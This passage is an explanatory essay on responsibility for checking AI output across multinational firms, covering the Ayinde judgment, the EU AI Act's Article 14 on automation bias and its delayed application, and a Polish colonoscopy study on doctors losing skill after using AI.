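English courts hold the professional who uses research responsible for checking it. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which also dealt with the Qatar National Bank claim, the Divisional Court was enforcing the duties that lawyers owe to the court. Expert Witness quotes the judgment as requiring lawyers who research with AI to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. A lawyer therefore still has this duty when a tool or a client abroad did the research. But this duty doesn't determine how the London and Warsaw firms should share the client's loss, which would probably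 depend on their contracts.

A shared brand may not help the client either. Deloitte describes its national firms as legally separate, each liable only for its own acts and omissions. A client who hires one of these firms may assume that the whole organisation is responsible for the work. The client should therefore find out which firm has agreed to check the AI's output and which would pay for an error.

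Responsibility can be unclear within a single company too. One manager Norkin and Kirchner interviewed said that the person who produces a piece of work is responsible for it. In the example of the missing lease condition, that person could be whoever ran the summary tool in Warsaw or the analyst who wrote the memo in London. Li and Baruah recommend that companies tell employees clearly who must validate AI output.

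### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains an explicit rule about automation bias, but the rule does not apply yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively, including by understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The supplier must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, especially if the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

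Article 14 was due to apply to many of these systems from August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

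The law firm Cooley explains that the Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people use the AI's output in the EU. A London company that used AI to rank applicants for jobs in Warsaw would probably have to comply. The analyst's memo about a lease and market growth probably falls outside Article 14, because ordinary business research is not on the high-risk list. Contracts, professional rules and company policy would therefore still govern most of the cross-border decisions described here.

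Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. Training on AI did not stop wrong recommendations from misleading the doctors in Pakistan. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on AI suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a supplier can warn reviewers about over-reliance but can't stop their employer from giving them 30 seconds per case. The paper also questions how authorities could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. Article 14 does not mention the opposite tendency, rejecting correct output.

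### Loss of skill

Reviewers can override an AI only if they still know enough to recognise its mistakes. The best-known evidence that using AI may erode such skills comes from four medical centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. It compared the examinations they did without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those they did without it in the three months after.

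Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards the rate was 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000.

But the patients in the earlier and later periods may have differed, because the researchers could not randomly assign them. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, also lower than their earlier rate without it. Loss of skill alone doesn't easily explain that, since the AI was there to help. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The result does not establish that AI caused the decline, but it is a good reason to run a longer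 study with a comparison group that never uses AI.

It is also a poor guide to how quickly a lawyer or an analyst would lose skill. An endoscopist looks for growths many times a day, while a lawyer may interpret a particular kind of lease only a few times a year. A multinational could also lose knowledge without any individual becoming less skilled. If colleagues abroad stop calling the Warsaw lawyer because they have summaries of her past advice, the company may not replace her when she leaves. Nobody would then notice when a change in the law made the summaries out of date.

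Uneven access to AI could suddenly expose a loss of skill. An engineer who has come to depend on a tool at one site might move to another where he isn't allowed to use it. Some of GlobalMFG's employees lacked such permission. A company could test for lost skills by occasionally asking staff to prepare a piece of work without AI and having a local expert assess it. The staff would also get to know an expert they could call.
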